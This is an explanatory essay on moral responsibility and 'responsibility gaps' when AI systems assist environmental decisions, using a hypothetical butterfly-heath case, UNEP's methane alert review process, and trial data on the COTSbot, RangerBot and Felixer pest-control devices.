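# Human responsibility when AI systems help make environmental decisions

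## What responsibility requires, and why AI may weaken it

Public agencies, companies and conservation groups use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide how to manage land, water, wildlife and pollution. Some of these systems rank options or draft text for an official. Others act on their own, for instance by stopping a machine or killing an animal. Since 2004, philosophers have argued about whether such systems might sometimes create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm that somebody ought to answer for, but no person meets the conditions for being responsible.

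Conservation scientists at Cambridge have worked on a tool called the AI Conservation Co-Pilot, which will guide decision-makers towards the best way to manage a particular type of land for a particular species. It draws on a database of conservation actions that took many experts 20 years to compile, according to the University of Cambridge's *To save nature, AI needs our help* (2025). Suppose a public agency buys a similar tool. A reserve manager uses it to plan how to manage a heath for a rare butterfly, the tool recommends clearing the scrub in April, and she approves the plan. Contractors clear the scrub, which was sheltering the caterpillars, and the colony dies out.

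### Control and knowledge

Whether the manager is responsible depends on two conditions that go back to Aristotle. *The problem of many hands* (Oxford University Press) paraphrases him as holding that people are responsible for an action if they voluntarily decide on it and are aware of what they are doing. The control condition is that she could influence what happened, and the knowledge condition is that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what could follow from it.

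The manager could have refused to sign, but the account of control that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998 requires more than the power to refuse. Fiorella Battaglia's *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026) summarises their requirement, "guidance control", as having two parts. The behaviour must come from a mechanism (roughly, a way of arriving at decisions) that the agent owns or identifies with, and that mechanism must be able to respond to reasons.

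One way to apply this is to ask whether the decision would change if the facts did. If the manager would have struck out the April date after a warden told her that caterpillars were feeding in the scrub, her own judgement was at work. If she signs whatever the tool produces, the reasons behind the plan passed through the model and its data rather than her judgement. That doesn't obviously excuse her, because she presumably chose to work that way, and a colleague's warning or an earlier failure could have changed her mind. The account therefore tends to push responsibility back to an earlier decision, provided that a person made and understood it. The later idea of meaningful human control applies similar thinking to machines. It requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its behaviour trace back to a person who understands it.

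The difficult part of the knowledge condition is deciding what someone should have known. Sam Reynolds, a Cambridge zoologist who worked on the Co-Pilot, says that the data behind most AI tools gets very little scrutiny, that people often don't know to check it, and that in many cases they couldn't find out if they tried. If the manager could have looked up how few studies of her butterfly the database held, and didn't bother, her ignorance is a poor excuse. She has a better excuse if the vendor discloses nothing about its data, but then somebody has to explain why the agency bought a tool that its staff couldn't check.

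### What people mean by "responsible"

"Responsibility" can mean several things, and much confusion about AI comes from switching between these meanings. The simplest is causing harm. The tool, the manager and the contractors all helped cause the loss of the butterflies. A cold May may have contributed too, though nobody would blame the weather. Another meaning is liability, a legal duty to pay for or repair damage. It may exist without fault, so the law could require the agency to restore the heath even if everyone there had acted sensibly.

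*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four further forms of responsibility and argues that AI can create a separate gap in each.

Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong. Blame gives the injured an outlet, but it also supports shared norms, gives people a reason to take care and often goes along with compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use automated driving to show how AI creates more excuses. A driver operates the car with a manufacturer's assistance system, which relies on digital systems from a second company, perhaps a learning component from a third, and data from other drivers. Separate public agencies set vehicle standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. After a crash, each of them may be able to say truthfully that they could not have predicted or prevented it. The more often that happens, the less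 incentive everyone has to take care, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

Moral accountability, being able and obliged to explain one's reasons to those affected, is a milder form of responsibility. Suppose a volunteer who has counted butterflies on the heath for years asks the manager why the clearing had to happen in April. She owes him an answer, and if she can say only that the tool ranked April first, she hasn't fully explained the decision. That would be true even if the colony had thrived. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis because it came from a deep-learning system, which works out its own patterns from a large set of known cases. Even the designers cannot fully trace how such a system tells a positive case from a negative one. Developers also keep their data and methods secret from competitors, and therefore from users.

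Officials also have a duty of public accountability. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, describes this as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliamentary committee. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. AI strains this relationship by moving discretion from officials to the people who build the systems. Caseworkers who once used their own judgement now work within systems for which programmers wrote the rules and analysts selected the data, often at private firms that are not politically accountable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the software that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. A committee can summon the reserve manager,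 but the engineer who decided how the tool weighs butterflies against the cost of mowing may work for a vendor the committee doesn't know about.

Active responsibility is the duty of the people who design, buy or use a system to see, before anything goes wrong, that it does no harm and serves its purpose. Some people never notice this duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that she is not responsible for preventing any damage they do to privacy or political freedom. Others know their duty but lack the training or courage to act on it, like soldiers who misuse a new weapon under pressure from their superiors.

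The classification is useful in practice because a remedy for one gap can leave another open. A payment to restore the heath, for example, leaves the volunteer's question unanswered. It is less clear that all four should be called gaps. A person who knows of a duty, can fulfil it and neglects it is to blame in the ordinary way. The more troubling possibility is harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame.

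### The claim that AI opens a gap

The argument that AI may weaken responsibility starts from the conditions for blame. To deserve blame for a harm, a person must have had some control over it and must have known, or been in a position to know, that it could happen. A system that keeps learning from its surroundings may behave in ways that neither its designers nor its users can predict. If that behaviour does harm, the argument goes, everyone involved has a valid excuse and the machine cannot deserve blame, so nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, concluded that societies must either give up holding people responsible for what learning machines do or stop using them. Some critics reply that people already live with accidents for which nobody is to blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) objects that the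 current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

### Many hands

Similar gaps in responsibility existed before machine learning. Since at least 1980, political theorists have written about the "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute too little to deserve blame for what they cause together. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines the problem as a situation in which one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of the individuals responsible.

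Pollution is the standard example. Galvin and Harris (2014) point out that a single car ride does no serious environmental harm, since its emissions are too diffuse to produce smog or alter the climate. Millions of rides do both, yet each driver can correctly say that staying at home would have made no difference.

The heath case involves fewer people, but the pattern is similar. Researchers compiled the database and found little on this butterfly. A developer decided how the tool should handle thin evidence, a purchasing officer accepted the vendor's assurances, and the manager signed off. A contractor noticed some caterpillars and assumed someone had already considered them. None of these acts alone would have killed the colony.

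AI lengthens the chain and may add a link that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. The problem of many hands also differs in kind from the gap that Matthias described. With many hands, the group could have foreseen the harm if its members had combined what each of them knew. An organisation can address this, for example by giving one named person the job of combining that information. Matthias's worry is that even the group could not have foreseen the harm. It seems worth checking which of these has happened before declaring a responsibility gap, since a failure to pass on information can easily be mistaken for unpredictable behaviour by the machine.

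Not every gap in responsibility is a problem. Using climate change as their example, van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011) argue in *The Problem of Many Hands* that it depends on why one distributes responsibility and whether one is looking backward or forward. If the purpose is to blame people fairly, it may be right that nobody is blamed, but if it is to prevent future losses, a gap means that nobody is responsible for preventing them.

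### Three ways of dividing the work

How far these worries apply depends on how the work is divided between the person and the machine. In the example so far, the system makes a proposal, but nothing happens to the heath until the manager signs, so she has control at least on paper. Her knowledge is in doubt, because she may not understand the proposal well enough to have a reason to refuse it.

An agency could also let the system act unless a person objects. The tool books the contractors, and the clearing starts on Monday unless the manager cancels it. Her silence has the same effect as her approval. People can deserve blame for failing to act, but only if they had a real chance to act, so whether she deserves blame depends partly on whether the notice reached her, how long she had to respond, and how many other notices came in that morning.

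The system may also act alone, say by sending out a robotic cutter whenever its sensors detect enough scrub. No one then decides anything about April or this particular heath, though people do decide to build the cutter, buy it, set its threshold and leave it running. If anyone is responsible, it must be through those choices, which they made months earlier without this case in mind.

The boundaries between oversight roles are not sharp. A manager who gets three hundred proposals a day and a target for clearing them will in practice object to a few and approve the rest with little scrutiny, whatever her official role.

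### Why environmental harm is a hard case already

Environmental philosophers had described a similar problem that did not involve machines. The Architectural League (2013) quotes Dale Jamieson's worry that "the global environment may be destroyed, yet no one will be responsible." Stephen Gardiner's *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006), which is about climate change, gives the fullest account of how this could happen.

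Gardiner starts from three features of the problem. Causes and effects are dispersed, because emissions from anywhere affect the climate everywhere. Agency is fragmented, because the emitters are a vast number of individuals and institutions with no structure for acting together. And the institutions that might supply such a structure are inadequate. He models the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which sensible individual choices produce an outcome that everyone regrets. Every country would rather have all countries restrict their pollution than have none do so, but each prefers not to restrict its own, whatever the others do. Enforceable penalties would change this calculation, but no global body could reliably impose them.

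The long delay between emissions and their effects makes this worse. Gardiner quotes an estimate by David Archer that 17–33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years, and 7% after a hundred thousand. The present generation gets cheap energy while leaving most of the damage to later ones. Countries that pollute at the same time can at least bargain with one another, but people who live centuries apart cannot, and each new generation is tempted to pass on the damage in the same way once it comes to power.

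Kingston's *Climate Change as a three part ethical problem* describes a disagreement between Jamieson and Gardiner about what follows. Jamieson thinks that conventional ethical concepts, which concern duties to other humans, cannot capture the duty to respond to climate change, but that a responsibility to respect nature might. Gardiner replies that the ethical responsibility is clear and that the failure of institutions to respond creates a political problem. When AI helps make environmental decisions, Gardiner's view implies that it would help a great deal to work out who did what through which system and to build institutions that can hold those people accountable. If Jamieson is right, even a perfect record of who approved what would not fully account for responsibility, because the ordinary idea of one person wronging another doesn't fit the case.

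Agency is far less fragmented in some environmental decisions than in climate change. A heath, for example, has a boundary, an owner and a manager. Several of the other difficulties of climate change also arise in small cases.

Environmental harm can take years to appear. If spring clearing thins out a butterfly population over eight years, the manager may approve dozens of similar plans before anyone can see that the tool's advice was bad. Its developers will wait just as long for the evidence they need to correct it. Causes are also uncertain. The colony may have died because of the clearing, a hot summer or a neighbour's pesticide, and both blame and liability usually depend on establishing which. Some losses are also irreversible. If the heath held the last colony of its kind, there is nothing to restore and nobody to compensate. Active responsibility matters more when repair is impossible,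 because care can only help before the harm is done.

Much of the philosophy of responsibility assumes that the injured party can speak up. Stephen Darwall, as Battaglia explains, bases responsibility on the claims and demands that people make on one another. P. F. Strawson bases it on feelings between people, such as resentment and gratitude. Some victims of environmental harm cannot make demands, including butterflies, ecosystems and people who will be born in 2150. *A Perfect Moral Storm*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Gardiner's book of the same name, quotes his remark that "There is no one to properly hold us accountable." Gardiner also notes that poor countries, which are the most vulnerable to climate change, are badly placed to hold rich ones accountable.

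Battaglia suggests that people can turn resentment on themselves when they see that they have failed to respect the limits of the environment. This seems a weak safeguard for an agency with a backlog, though it may describe a good conscience. In practice, a regulator, court or campaign group has to question the decision-maker because the victim cannot. Public accountability therefore matters more in environmental cases than in fields such as medicine, where a patient can question her doctor directly. It is also the form of accountability that weakens when discretion moves to a vendor's engineers.

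### A human in the loop

The usual official answer to all this is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each machine output before it takes effect. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) does this in its Methane Alert and Response System, which searches satellite data for large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and notifies the governments and companies concerned. UNEP's 2026 report *Spotlighting Opportunity*, as quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Earth Today* (2026), describes the outputs of UNEP's AI models as statistical inferences and says that AI systems "lack contextual understanding needed for decision-making". At least two analysts must therefore review every detection independently.

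This meets both conditions for responsibility rather well. The analysts can reject a detection, and what they judge, a plume in a satellite image, already exists for them to inspect. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UN press release, AI-assisted workflows identified 80–85% of confirmed detections before expert review. The analysts found the other 15–20% themselves, which suggests that they do more than approve the AI's detections. According to the same release, AI also lets them process 12 to 15 times more data. But people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so whether two approvals amount to two judgements depends on how long each analyst has for an image and how often they reject a detection.

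This arrangement may not work as well for other decisions. The manager who approves an April clearing has no picture to check. The tool predicts how a heath will respond over several years, and she can test that prediction only against her own experience, which may be more limited than the database. *Artificial intelligence for environmental crime enforcement* (2026), from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), recommends a human in the loop for enforcement as well, to ensure accuracy, accountability and an understanding of context. It also finds that the data systems, institutions and laws on which AI depends are often weakest where environmental crime is most common. Without reliable records or a clear legal mandate, an inspector would struggle to overrule an AI system.

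The methane system also shows that AI can make responsibility easier to assign, because an operator who has received an alert can no longer claim not to know about the leak. WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency, quotes UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, as saying that inaction "is not an oversight – it is a choice." By July 2026 the system had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries, and governments and operators had responded to only 13% of them. The two analysts who approve an alert are responsible for its accuracy, but their approval doesn't make the recipient fix the leak or explain why not. UNEP wants countries to respond to 80% of major alerts by 2030. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) reports that 13 countries had reached that rate by November.

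## Robots that kill invasive animals

In the methane system, analysts check every detection before an alert goes out. Some pest-control machines have no such check. Once a person switches one on, it identifies and poisons animals without anyone approving each poisoning. If AI can cause harm for which no one is responsible, these machines are a good place to look for an example.

COTSbot and its successor RangerBot, both designed in Australia, are underwater robots that search the Great Barrier Reef for crown-of-thorns starfish and kill them by injection. The Felixer, also Australian, is a box that stands beside a track and squirts poison at feral cats. The cats are invasive, but the starfish is native to the reef, as the Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Expanding our toolkit in the fight against crown-of-thorns starfish* points out, and becomes a pest only when its numbers rise sharply.

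### COTSbot and RangerBot

One crown-of-thorns starfish on a hectare of coral does little damage, and it may help slower-growing corals by eating the fast-growing ones. Fifteen per hectare is too many, according to the engineering society ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, and an outbreak can bring several times that number. Divers kill the starfish by hand, but there are too few divers to cover the Great Barrier Reef, which is about 1,500 miles long. In 2015 Matthew Dunbabin and Feras Dayoub, roboticists at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), built a robot called COTSbot to work alongside the divers.

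Dunbabin had tried something similar about ten years earlier. His first software looked for the starfish's spiky texture but was only about 65% accurate, partly because some corals are spiky too. Killing the starfish was also difficult because each one needed up to 20 injections. Researchers at James Cook University then found that a single dose of bile salts was enough, which made the job feasible for a robot.

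Dayoub trained the new software on thousands of pictures, many of them from cameras that divers wore while culling. *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish* (Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke, 2015) describes a version that uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote on whether part of an image shows the starfish, which yields a probability. Because the robot is moving, the software also uses a particle filter to follow a possible starfish from one frame to the next. The filter keeps many guesses about where the starfish is and gives more weight to those that the forest rates as likely.

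COTSbot can inject an object when the probability that it is a crown-of-thorns starfish is above a set level. Below that level, the robot photographs the object for a human expert to identify and stores the answer for later use, the technology magazine CIO reported. Someone has to choose the level, and lowering it means more dead starfish and fewer photographs to review, but also more mistakes.

COTSbot cruises 1.1 metres above the coral because its cameras lose focus if it gets any closer. Its arm reaches only 0.9 metres, so it has to descend to inject and then climb back. The injection takes about five seconds. The robot carries enough poison for 200 doses and can search for eight hours. If the arm misses, the needle may lodge in the coral and a diver has to free it.

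In the reef trials, COTSbot spent much of its time tethered to a boat. At first, the researchers watched through its cameras, verified each starfish and approved each injection. Once they were satisfied, they let it work alone and monitored the results, according to Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2016).

The published accuracy figures are high. The team claimed "well over 99%" in IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* (2015). QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018) gives 99.4% for RangerBot, without saying how many images the test used or how the errors divided between false alarms and missed starfish. If the camera passes 10,000 objects, 100 of them starfish, 99.4% accuracy means 60 mistakes. If all of them were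 false alarms, the robot would give 160 injections, 60 of them to something other than starfish. Dunbabin told Australian Geographic, in *New killer robot set to destroy pests on the Great Barrier Reef*, that the goal was to avoid any false positives. He also says that the injection harms nothing else on the reef, in which case a false alarm mostly wastes bile salts.

Neither robot seems to be killing starfish today. RangerBot still needed operational testing and approvals when it launched in August 2018. Its makers soon adapted it to spread coral larvae instead, and tested this on Vlasoff Reef late that year, according to the Colombian magazine Semana's *Crearon un robot para destruir una plaga marina*. Dunn (2024), in *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, found no online video of either robot injecting a starfish, and no mention of RangerBot doing so after 2018. She belongs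 to a firm with a rival drone, which may be a reason to discount her findings, but they are consistent with a July 2026 update from the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority. The update credits divers, who spent 17,528 hours under water, with the year's cull of 64,879 starfish, and doesn't mention robots. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) calls COTSbot "a front line of defense", which is hard to reconcile with this evidence.

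### The Felixer

Felixers are killing cats. The Australian regulator registered them in late 2022, and South West NRM's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* describes a trial of the latest model in Western Australian forests in 2025 and 2026.

The original Felixer design uses no machine learning. *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) describes four laser range-finders (LiDAR) arranged in a diamond. The device fires if an animal crosses two of the beams at the same moment and at about the same distance, stays below the top beam, doesn't block the bottom beam for longer than a walking cat's legs would, and moves at roughly the speed of a cat or fox. A cartridge then squirts a gel containing the poison 1080 onto the animal's flank, and cats swallow the gel when they lick themselves clean. The Felixer photographs everything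 that passes and records to the millisecond when each beam was broken.

The longest published field trial of Felixer traps ran for 30 months in Sturt National Park, New South Wales. Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024) report in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* that animals, vehicles and windblown objects passed the traps 17,425 times. The traps fired 304 times, hitting 292 cats, a fox, nine kangaroos, a tumbleweed in a dust storm and a greater bilby, a threatened marsupial that the project was trying to re-establish. None of the 273 people who walked past set one off.

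Rickards and colleagues ran their trial in Tasmania with no poison loaded, mostly on the less cautious "aggressive" setting. They expected quolls, native predators about the size of a cat, to be at risk. Quolls were almost perfectly safe, because their shorter legs and bounding gait break the sensor beams differently from cats. Endangered Tasmanian devils were at greater risk than quolls.

| Trial | Animal | Passes | Share classed as a target |
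|---|---|---|---|
| Pedler and colleagues | Feral cat | 1,144 | 25.5% |
| Pedler and colleagues | Kangaroos, conservative setting | 979 | 0.41% |
| Pedler and colleagues | Kangaroos, standard setting | 222 | 2.25% |
| Pedler and colleagues | Greater bilby | 163 | 0.6% |
| Rickards and colleagues | Tasmanian devil | 528 | 23.1% |
| Rickards and colleagues | Common wombat | 25 | 12% |
| Rickards and colleagues | Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 0.2% |

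Pedler and colleagues put the device's "target specificity" at 99.93%, meaning that it fired at 0.07% of the things it should have ignored, which included thousands of mice and vehicles that look nothing like a cat. Of its 304 shots, 11 hit something other than a cat or fox, or about one in 28. Both figures are correct, but a manager who wants to know how often the device will poison the wrong animal needs the second, plus a count of each kind of animal nearby.

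An animal that is hit does not always die. A cartridge holds 8 milligrams of the poison 1080. Based on the toxicity figures that Rickards and colleagues cite, that is enough to kill half of young Tasmanian devils weighing 1.9 kilograms and half of eastern grey kangaroos weighing nearly 28 kilograms.

Felixers designed for the desert did worse elsewhere. In *The bush turkey among the cats*, Reardon-Smith (2025) reports that they have fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. The makers then added a camera with image-recognition software. Rangers level the ground in front of the sensors. They usually run the device only as a camera for several months, until it stops mistaking local animals for cats, and then load the poison. A parks employee told Reardon-Smith, "Everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm".

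### A dead bilby and Matthias's argument

A Felixer in Sturt National Park hit a bilby in a fenced reserve that exists to protect bilbies. If a bilby died this way, would anybody be responsible?

Matthias argued that responsibility for a machine depends on being able to predict and control it. He thought that people could do this when machines followed rules people had written, but that a learning machine derives its own rules from data and may keep changing them in use.

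The step about learning fails in this case. All 11 of the wrong shots in Sturt National Park came from the older models, which classify animals by rules about beams, distance and speed that engineers wrote. The model with the AI camera made none, but it ran for only 601 nights. At the older models' rate, one would expect one or two wrong shots in that time, so its clean record is only weak evidence that it makes fewer mistakes. Still, the machine that hit a bilby was the kind that Matthias thought unproblematic. The older models' logs would even help to explain such mistakes. The kangaroos, for instance, were moving slowly on all fours and broke both side beams.

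Matthias's argument fits COTSbot better. Dayoub said in 2015 that the robot would continue to learn from experience in the field, but in QUT's (2015) description, people label the doubtful photographs before these enter the robot's memory. If a person mislabels a sea cucumber, an investigator could find that person's mistake. Matthias's worry would apply in full to a robot that retrained itself on its own unchecked identifications, but neither the starfish robots nor the Felixer appears to do this.

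His first premise is more vulnerable because it makes responsibility depend on too much prediction. A ranger can't predict whether the next bilby will set off the device, but a farmer who lays poison bait can't predict which animal will eat it either. We still hold the farmer responsible, because he knows that bait sometimes kills the wrong animal and he chose where to put it.

### Sparrow's search for someone to blame

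In *Killer Robots* (2007), which is about autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow reached a conclusion similar to Matthias's by considering, one at a time, each party that might be responsible. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon killed people it should have spared.

Sparrow says the programmers have two excuses. They may have warned that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever used it anyway accepted the risk. And if the system is really autonomous, it will make choices they didn't intend or foresee. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander ordered the weapon into action but didn't choose its targets, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it seems to blame the commander. Blaming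 the machine is pointless because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

With the Felixer, the programmers' first excuse is fairly strong. The makers built a conservative setting for places with many native animals, although it misses more cats. This excuse leaves no gap, because responsibility passes to the people who armed the device. The second excuse requires a machine with something like reasons of its own, and the Felixer, which works by timing breaks in laser beams, is far from having them.

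Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires a long-range weapon stays responsible if the shot lands in the wrong place. He thinks autonomous weapons are different because the machine, rather than chance, selects the target. The Felixer seems more like the long-range weapon. It selects targets only in the sense that a mousetrap does, and the person who set it knows roughly how the selection works.

Johannes Himmelreich goes further in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that the case for a responsibility gap assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and that this is false even for advanced weapons. Being in command can itself be a form of control. The Sturt trial makes this plausible. For its first 24 months, the New South Wales parks service allowed only the conservative setting, so although it chose none of the shots, it had a good deal of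 control over how many kangaroos the Felixers hit.

Himmelreich's reply is less convincing when the person in command knows little. QUT advertised that anyone could learn to operate RangerBot in 15 minutes and hoped that community groups would use it. A volunteer with that training has some control because she can stop the robot, but she may not know how often it mistakes other animals for starfish. If she doesn't, the people who decided that 15 minutes was enough share responsibility for her ignorance.

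Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) questions whether machines act by themselves. In his view, a person who uses a self-driving car or a military robot acts jointly with it and supervises the joint action. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child may do much of the work, but the adult started the robbery, set its aim and could have called it off, so the adult is the one to hold responsible. For machines, Nyholm would ask whose goals the joint action serves, who can start and stop it, who supervises it and who understands how the system works.

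The tethered COTSbot trials fit this description perfectly. Felixers fit it less well. They serve the rangers' goals, and rangers can switch them off, but nobody is watching when a bilby walks past at night. In the Sturt trial, the data stayed on a flash drive until someone uploaded it, so the rangers supervised a season of shots mostly after they had been fired. The manufacturer also released 11 upgrades of the device's software during the trial, partly in response to data from sites across Australia. By Nyholm's questions, the company looks like a second supervisor, and it may understand the system better than the rangers do.

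Few people defend holding the machine itself responsible. Daniel Tigard comes closest, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He thinks responsibility is a flexible set of practices, some of which people can extend to machines, for example by correcting or restricting them. The Felixer's makers did correct it after it fired on bush turkeys and koalas, but this looks like ordinary repair, and calling it responsibility doesn't get anyone an explanation or an apology. Tigard is more convincing when he says that other forms of responsibility remain even if people can't find anyone to blame, since a parks agency can still answer questions about a dead bilby. Experiments can test whether people do in fact blame robots.

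### Accidents and accepted error rates

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish mistakes that nobody could be expected to foresee from mistakes that happen at a known rate. Nobody could have been expected to foresee that a Felixer would shoot a tumbleweed in a dust storm. But a manager who armed one where Tasmanian devils live, after reading Rickards and colleagues, would know that on the settings they tested it might fire at nearly a quarter of the devils that walked past, though not which ones. She would have accepted that risk, so being unable to predict a particular death would not excuse her.

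Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer build on something like this distinction in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017). They say there is a responsibility gap only if it seems fitting to hold someone to account to a certain degree, but there is nobody whom it is fitting to hold to account to that degree. They doubt that autonomous machines produce this combination. If the people who armed the device took a risk they shouldn't have, they are to blame for taking it. If they took proper care, what happened was an accident, and it isn't clear why anyone should be blamed.

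The formal definition in Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, makes the case of the accepted rate more precise. Beckers wrote it with AI systems in mind, but it works just as well for a ranger choosing a setting. Leaving aside some refinements, a person who does *a* is responsible for an outcome *O* if *a* caused *O* and the person believed that some alternative *a′* would have made it less likely:

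Pr(*O* | *a′*) < Pr(*O* | *a*)

Here the choice is between the standard setting and the conservative one, and the outcome is a shot at a kangaroo. The Sturt figures imply about 22 shots per thousand kangaroo passes on the standard setting and four on the conservative one. These estimates are based on only nine shots, so the true difference could be smaller or larger, but anyone who knew the figures and chose the standard setting would meet the condition about belief. It is harder to show that the setting caused a particular shot. An engineer might be able to use the stored beam timings to rerun the pass under the conservative rules and see whether the device would still have fired.

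For Beckers, blame also depends on how much harm the alternative would have done, so this doesn't settle whether the ranger is to blame. The Sturt bilby was hit on the standard setting, inside a fenced refuge where the team was trying to remove a single cat. The conservative setting would have made the cat harder to kill, giving it more time to eat bilbies. Someone who weighed those risks and chose the standard setting would be responsible for the bilby's death but might not deserve blame.

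Someone had dragged the ground in front of the device smooth to make cat tracks visible, and this may have changed how the bilby crossed the beams. If rangers knew that dragging could do this, it was careless to do it before arming the device. If nobody knew, the first shot was an accident, but the log of that shot gave the rangers reason to be careful the next time.

People can come to accept a rate of other accidents in the same way. The first bush turkey that a Felixer shot in the rainforest may have surprised everyone. By the tenth, the rangers had a record of the problem and were choosing to leave the device armed. Running the device in photo-only mode first can reveal such mistakes before they do harm, so an agency that skips this kind of test has little basis for claiming surprise. In Western Australia, the Department of Biodiversity, Conservation and Attractions' *Felixer trials in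 the southern jarrah forest* (2023) describes tests with penned numbats, a rare marsupial, and photo-only runs in the forest before anyone used poison.

Somebody also has to decide what rate of mistaken activations is acceptable. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* describes a test of the device by Moseby, McGregor and Read in arid South Australia. The researchers wanted less than 5% of activations to involve non-target animals, so that people could use the device safely near towns and threatened species. All 33 shots hit cats. A 5% limit might be lenient for kangaroos, which are common, and far too high for a species with 200 survivors.

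In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others. They think we should worry instead about a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. On this view, loading the Tasmanian Felixers with poison would have created a control gap before any devils died. I think this is the most useful idea in the debate for an agency deciding whether to buy a Felixer, because the agency can measure the risk in advance but can only discuss blame afterwards.

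### What the defenders can still say

Defenders of the gap can answer that agreeing to a risk is a smaller fault than killing an animal, and sometimes no fault at all. If a human shooter carelessly killed a bilby, we would blame him for its death. When a Felixer kills one, we can blame a manager for approving a setting, perhaps two years earlier and for decent reasons. That may be less blame than the death seems to warrant, which would count as a gap under Köhler, Roughley and Sauer's own definition. The three would reply that the comparison is unfair, since the shooter was careless and the manager wasn't. Much depends on whether one thinks a machine's mistake still warrants blame when everyone involved took proper care.

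In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs says that those who warn of responsibility gaps haven't made clear when gaps arise, or why they would be so bad if they did. One common fear is that people will take less care if nobody can be blamed. This seems manageable for a parks agency, since a regulator can withdraw a permit without proving that anyone was to blame. Sparrow's objection to killing in war without a responsible person is also harder to apply to pest control, because pest control has no equally settled principle that somebody must answer for each death.

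Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant offer a different defence in *Find the Gap* (2024). They give up the claim that machines are special because people can't predict or control them, arguing that human beings often lack full knowledge and control of their own actions too. They think the remaining gap is one of vulnerability, because people who hold one another responsible are exposed to each other's reactions and a machine isn't exposed to anything. A ranger who shot a bilby would have to face her colleagues and might lie awake over it, which could make her more careful in a way that a software upgrade can't reproduce.

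Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap, which offers another reply to the sceptics, since most of their arguments concern blame. With the AI camera, the robot may shoot fewer native animals than it did under the laser rules, but rangers may be less able to explain the shots that go wrong. An agency might reasonably accept that tradeoff, but it would still owe the public some explanation of why it did.

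The dispute was still open in 2025 and 2026, but the strong claim that nobody is responsible had lost support to narrower ones. For example, Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) uses separate concepts for failures of knowledge and misplaced control. Both apply to pest control more easily than the original concept did. A volunteer who doesn't know RangerBot's error rate has a problem of knowledge, and a ranger who answers for a device that the manufacturer keeps altering has a problem of control. An agency can address the first by publishing the error rate and the second by testing each upgrade before it arms the device again.

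### Killing the right animal

In *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Justin Donhauser complained that robot ethics had paid almost no attention to machines built to study, protect or repair ecosystems. They argued that such robots raise ethical and practical problems of their own. One of these is that a robot can do harm even when it identifies every animal correctly.

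Crown-of-thorns starfish belong on the reef in small numbers, so a fleet of robots that gave a lethal injection to every one it found would eventually do damage, even if it identified them all correctly. The Reef Authority aims only to reduce their numbers to a level at which coral grows faster than it is lost. Where live coral covers less than 40% of a reef, it wants divers to find fewer than 0.04 starfish per minute of searching. Where there is more coral, it tolerates up to 0.08.

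Those limits assume a human diver. A robot that searches in straight lines, at night, with different eyesight, would find starfish at a different rate, so someone would have to work out a new limit and build it into the robot's instructions. If nobody did, and the robots cleared a reef of a native species, the recognition software would have worked as designed, and the fault would lie with the people who sent the robots out without deciding when they should stop.

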